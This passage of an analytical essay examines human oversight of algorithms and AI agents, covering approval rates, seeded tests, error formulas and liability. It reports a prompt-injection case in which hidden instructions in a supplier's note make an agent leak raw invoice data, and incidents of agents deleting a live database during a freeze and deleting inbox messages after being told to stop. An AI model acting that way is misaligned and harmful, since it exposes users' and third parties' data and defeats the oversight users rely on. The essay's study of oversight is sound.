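Ben Green, who ran the experiments on bail and loan decisions with Yiling Chen, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that mandate human oversight and argues that they require people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as noticing bad advice and overriding the algorithm only when it is wrong.

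If he is right, a failed safeguard makes a flawed tool easier to adopt and keep, because an agency can answer complaints by saying that a person always has the final word. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result, so an oversight rule can create a moral crumple zone. *Loomis* partly fits this argument. The court allowed a secret tool that nobody had validated locally because a judge would remain in charge.

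Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The burden would fall on the agency rather than on the person reviewing a case.

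Some later evidence is more favourable to human reviewers than Green's argument would suggest. In the Larimer and Northampton trials, agencies got better results when staff had a score and kept the final say. But those trials compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, so they support adopting the tool more directly than relying on staff to catch its errors. The trials also show how an agency could meet Green's standard. It can't know how its staff will use a tool until they try it, but it can run a limited randomised trial before committing to it.

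### What a reviewer offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list others, including justifying a decision and providing someone to hold accountable. A person facing jail or the loss of a child may reasonably want to explain their situation to someone who can understand it, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes. Courts give defendants a hearing for reasons beyond predicting their behaviour.

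But human review serves these purposes only if the person affected can explain their situation and the reviewer can change the outcome. In Kentucky's bail calls, a judge made every decision, but the defendant had no chance to explain anything. A reviewer who can't change the outcome can offer sympathy at most. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a human's presence makes anyone accountable or is largely symbolic.

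People also need information to contest a decision. Crick points out that they may not know that AI affected a decision about them, and that a general description of a system may not help them understand what happened in their own case. A right to reasons and a fair appeal might therefore help them more than a silent reviewer who approves every file. Cases that nobody appeals still need checks, because people who never complain can be wronged too, for example by a needless investigation that they believe was routine.

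Dignity is a persuasive reason to let people be heard by someone with authority, but it is not evidence that human review makes decisions more accurate. A law that relies on human review for both purposes needs separate evidence for each.

### Designs for better review

An agency that keeps human review can change how it works. Which change is worth making depends on what is going wrong.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
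|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for overrides | Careless or biased exceptions | In use in Kentucky and at ICE; no study isolates its effect |
| Written reasons for agreement too | Agreement without thought | Laboratory support for a related idea; no field trial |
| Audits of both | Errors that nobody questions | Proposed |
| Seeded test cases | Unnoticed faults and fading attention | Established in airport security; mainly a research method elsewhere |
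| Protected time | Too little time to examine the case | Proposed; no direct test in these settings |
| Liability on the organisation | Blame that falls on front-line staff | In force under the GDPR; effect on review unmeasured |

Requiring a reason only for overrides makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it. This may be useful where people override the tool badly, as most judges did in the mid-Atlantic city, but it also discourages reviewers from correcting the mistakes of a faulty tool.

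Asking for reasons either way removes that imbalance. *Loomis* similarly requires judges to support the sentence on other grounds. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. But a written reason can become a formula, like the standard statement about validated risk assessments that opened many of the hearings in Esthappan's study.

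Audits have to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, because most of the errors may be there. Suppose reviewers follow 950 of 1,000 recommendations and override 50. If 4 percent of the agreements and 20 percent of the overrides are mistakes, that makes 38 wrong agreements and 10 wrong overrides. A supervisor who checks only overrides will miss 38 of the 48 errors. Auditors should also judge each case before they see the tool's output, or they may defer to it as well. Even then, they can check only what is in the file, which may not show informal changes to the tool's inputs.

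Seeded cases test a reviewer's attention more directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether staff notice them. A child-welfare agency could similarly include closed files with deliberately wrong scores in training sessions. If staff catch 30 of 50 wrong scores, the detection rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The agency should also enter test families whose correct scores it already knows. In Allegheny County, this might have exposed the software fault without relying on a screener to notice it. However, staff may be more alert when they suspect a test, and a court can't put a fictional defendant in front of a judge.

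A serious review requires protected time, but the heart-sound trial suggests that time alone is not enough. Protected time is also expensive. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in six hours has 108 seconds for each. Giving each case five minutes would take almost three reviewers. Proper review may therefore use up much of the staff time that an agency bought the tool to save.

Reviewers may also need help from other people. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the staff who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. She warns that a score that looks certain may discourage staff from consulting colleagues. Many reviewers work alone, whereas Larimer's teams discussed each referral together. The trial didn't compare the two arrangements. Regular contact with developers might have helped Allegheny's screeners, who didn't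 know which facts their tool used.

Making the organisation liable changes who is blamed, but does not in itself make reviewers pay closer attention. It does give the people who choose the tool, set the caseload and write the rules a reason to make review work. Front-line staff usually control none of these things. The Uber fine shows that regulators can impose such liability, but no study cited here measures whether it improves reviewers' decisions. An organisation might respond by discouraging overrides, if it expects that following an approved tool will be easier to defend in court. Regulators could make that defence harder by asking for the results of audits and seeded tests, and by treating decisions as unreviewed when the reviewer almost never catches a planted error.

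## Can human approval keep more capable AI safe?

A Kentucky judge hears one risk level for each defendant and makes one bail decision. The user of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may have to approve or reject dozens of actions in an afternoon, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls such approval requests the most common safeguard for agents. In tests from 2026, people stopped between about a seventh and three quarters of the harmful actions an agent proposed.

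### From one score to hundreds of actions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Permission requests mostly concern decisions about how to do the work.

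A single approval request may also leave out what makes an action harmful. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than the totals.

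A bail score usually comes without reasons, while an agent can write a persuasive explanation for whatever it proposes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. The paper also points out that the reviewer is usually the person who wants the task done. Refusing a request delays that person's own work, while the harm from a mistake may come later or fall on someone else. The paper recommends giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, but a person using a personal agent at home has no one else to review its requests.

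An agent's code is easier to check than a recommendation to detain a defendant, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, while a judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through its public programming interface. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, according to the same paper.

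### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, which is part of why the company thinks many users approve permission requests by reflex. But the 97 percent, like the Spanish police's 95 percent, could mean that nearly all the proposals are fine. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, rather than because it is dangerous.

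In its other, more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Still, they would have had to be almost four times as vigilant to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

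The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. They refused a larger share of the commands it blocked (137 of 937, or about 15 percent), so the mistakes that software misses may also be harder for people to see.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's February data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist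 anywhere else* emphasises that the increase in interruptions is small. Many interruptions have little to do with safety, including the 17 percent that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither the approval figures nor the interruption figures show how many mistakes users missed.

### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistakes and can also reject outputs that were right. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If the reviewer always puts right the errors they catch, the share of wrong results after review is:

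Final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the errors (c = 0.5) and overrides one in ten correct outputs (f = 0.1). If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, the reviewer misses 10 percentage points of error and adds 8, so review cuts the error rate from 20 to 18 percent. If a better AI is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the same reviewer misses 2.5 points and adds 9.5, so review raises the error rate from 5 to 12 percent. This happens because the better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and produces more correct outputs that the reviewer can override.

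Review reduces errors only when the final error is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

e > f / (c + f)

This reviewer is useful only if the AI is wrong more than 16.7 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors is useful only if they override fewer than 2.6 percent of the correct outputs.

Two experiments with agents give real values for c and f. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from a simulated agent, half of them harmful. Some volunteers saw only an ordinary permission request. Others also saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. Still others saw the request with those same facts arranged to show what the action would lead to. In the invoice example, this last display shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice data.

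In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Experiment and what reviewers saw | Bad actions stopped (c) | Good actions refused (f) | Review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than |
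|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: ordinary request | 45% | 8% | 16% of the time |
| Hossain and colleagues: full log | 68% | 13% | 16% of the time |
| Hossain and colleagues: consequences | 76% | 14% | 16% of the time |
| Yan: a request for every action | 60% | 6% | 9% of the time |

More information led people to stop more harmful actions but also to refuse more harmless ones, in about the same proportion, so the threshold stayed at 16 percent. The difference between the log and the display of consequences could be due to chance.

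Bad actions were far more common in both experiments than they are likely to be in ordinary use, which probably made participants more suspicious. Claude Code's users refuse only 3 percent of all requests, so they can't be refusing many good ones. But users who approve almost everything also provide little protection.

### When one error matters more than the rest

The formula counts every error equally. That is a reasonable start for medical diagnosis, where rejecting the right answer can hurt a patient as much as accepting a wrong one, but it is a poor fit for an agent that asks to delete a database, where a wrong refusal usually only causes a delay.

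If a harmful action is w times as bad as a needless refusal, review is worthwhile when w × e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. For the AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time and the reviewer who catches half of its errors, w must be above 3.8. Review in this case is harmful if all errors count equally, but worthwhile if a harmful action is four times as bad as a needless refusal.

Human review can still do more harm than good if the worst errors are also the hardest to spot. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are wrong. A needless refusal causes 1 unit of harm, 49 of the wrong actions cause 1 unit each, and the last one causes 500. Without review, the total harm is 549 units. A reviewer who has a 50 percent chance of catching each error, including the severe one, and refuses one in ten good actions reduces the expected harm to about 370. If that reviewer has only a 10 percent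 chance of catching the severe error, the expected harm rises to about 570, which is worse than no review.

An average catch rate is therefore a poor measure of safety when most errors are trivial. Developers need to know how often people stop the rare disastrous error, and Anthropic's 13.6 percent figure comes from commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

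In medicine, AI systems now outperform many of the people who might be asked to check them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with reference materials and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

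The cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes similar results from a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included real emergency cases. A reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors, and did better than the earlier GPT-4. The gap between AI and physicians has therefore been widening as new models replace old ones.

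On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO was wrong 20 percent of the time, as in the first example above. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis would raise the error rate to 53 percent. To lower it from 20 to 18 percent, a physician who caught half of the system's errors would also have to accept 72 of its 80 correct diagnoses in every 100 cases. Physicians working alone were right in only 47 of 100 cases, so at least 25 of those 72 would be diagnoses they would not have reached themselves.

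Physicians may be able to catch the errors of a more capable system, because checking a diagnosis against test results can be easier than thinking of it. But they would have to trust the system in many cases where they disagree with it, and still recognise the cases where it is wrong. Physicians in the heart-sound trial often failed to do this. If a later system is wrong only 5 percent of the time, even the physician who got the error rate down to 18 percent would make the results worse.

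### Do agents' users have what Allegheny's screeners had?

Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them and whether the available ways to intervene are effective. Allegheny's screeners met these conditions fairly well when a score was too low, because they could check the county's records, knew the work and could still recommend an investigation.

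An agent's user may have only the agent's own description of what it has done, so Hossain and colleagues designed their display to draw on a separate record of the agent's actions. A programmer can also inspect the files, but doing so for every request would take up much of the time the agent saves.

Knowing the subject does help. In Anthropic's coding data, experts reached a verified success in 15 percent of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4 percent for novices. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people will lose this knowledge as agents do more of the work, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They support this with research on automation, people's own reports and early studies of AI use, but they don't follow reviewers of agents over time. They also respond to the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they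 argue, returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen.

The user may also be unable to stop an agent in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, describes agents that return control only after a consequential action has begun or finished. It cites an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A bail judge's override takes effect because the court carries it out, whereas an agent's user has the same power only if separate software blocks the action until the user approves it.

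### How far the field evidence carries over

People's limits as reviewers don't depend much on how advanced the tool is. Like Allegheny's screeners, the people reviewing AI agents caught more mistakes when they had information beyond the recommendation or request.

Training can change an AI agent's behaviour, whereas a bail checklist doesn't adapt to the judge who reads it, so the checklist's errors aren't strategic. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and training then produces more of them. If Anthropic had counted approvals as successes in its test, it would have recorded a success for 86 percent of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this loop has occurred in practice, but if it does occur, the studies of courts and agencies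 would make human review of agents look better than it is. The studies could also overstate its value because judges and screeners are trained officials, while most users of agents have no training as reviewers.

Other differences make agents easier to control. A court can't release a defendant, see what happens and then start again, but an agent can often try an action on a copy of the data first. Its operator can also often log the action and undo it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of about a million agent actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

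This suggests saving people's attention for the few actions that can't be undone. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of about 16 seconds on an ordinary request and 33 seconds on one that displayed the action's consequences. At 16 seconds each, approving 1,000 actions would take about four and a half hours. If eight of those actions were irreversible, a person could review only those eight, at 33 seconds each, in under five minutes.

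But asking people to approve fewer actions won't necessarily make them more careful. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 54 percent of the seven, no better than the 60 percent among people who had to approve everything. Anthropic's estimate also treats each action separately. Copying the invoice data was reversible, but it made the later email harmful, so a person asked to approve that email needs to see the earlier step.

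Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the evidence supports this argument. Users can still have a say by setting limits in advance, examining irreversible actions and stopping the agent, provided that the software enforces those decisions.

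### Should approval make the user liable?

Developers have a reasonable argument that a user who approves an action should be responsible for it. The user knows what the task is for, which files matter and who may see them. If developers had to pay for every mistake that users approved, users would have less reason to read approval requests, and developers might block useful actions to protect themselves.

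This argument applies only to what the request disclosed. A user who approves "delete the customer database" has decided to delete it, but a user who approves sending report.csv to the auditor has not decided to send raw invoices that the request didn't mention. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 66 of 120 harmful actions when they saw an ordinary request and 29 of 120 when they saw the consequences. The developer chooses what to display, so holding users liable for all 66 approvals would remove much of the developer's reason to show the consequences.

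Even a clear request may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it well. A careless user isn't excused just because most people would also have clicked "approve", since a common habit can still be negligent. But the developer can foresee harm from such a common habit, and it can reduce the number of requests, add automated checks and make actions reversible. In one test, people caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands late in a session, so a developer can't plausibly assume that a user who has already approved fifty requests will review the next one carefully.

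A fair rule would shift liability to the user only if the developer could show that the approval request stated the likely consequence, that refusing would have stopped the action, and that people usually catch such errors in realistic tests. The developer should have to prove this because it holds the logs and can run the tests. A user who switched off the safeguards after a clear warning would bear more of the liability. This rule is a proposal, not current law, though the Workday and SCHUFA rulings also allow the company behind a tool to be held responsible when someone else takes the final step.

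A user's approval also shouldn't limit the rights of people who didn't give it. If the raw invoices reveal a supplier's confidential prices, the supplier should be able to claim compensation from whoever was at fault, and the user and developer can then dispute how to divide the cost. When the user is an employee, the employer may owe part of it for choosing the agent and setting the workload.

Automated checks weaken the developer's argument further. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used such checks by default, so users never see many of the agent's actions and can't be said to have approved them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It is fair to hold users responsible on the basis of that advice only if the agent stops before such a change and shows them what it is about to do.
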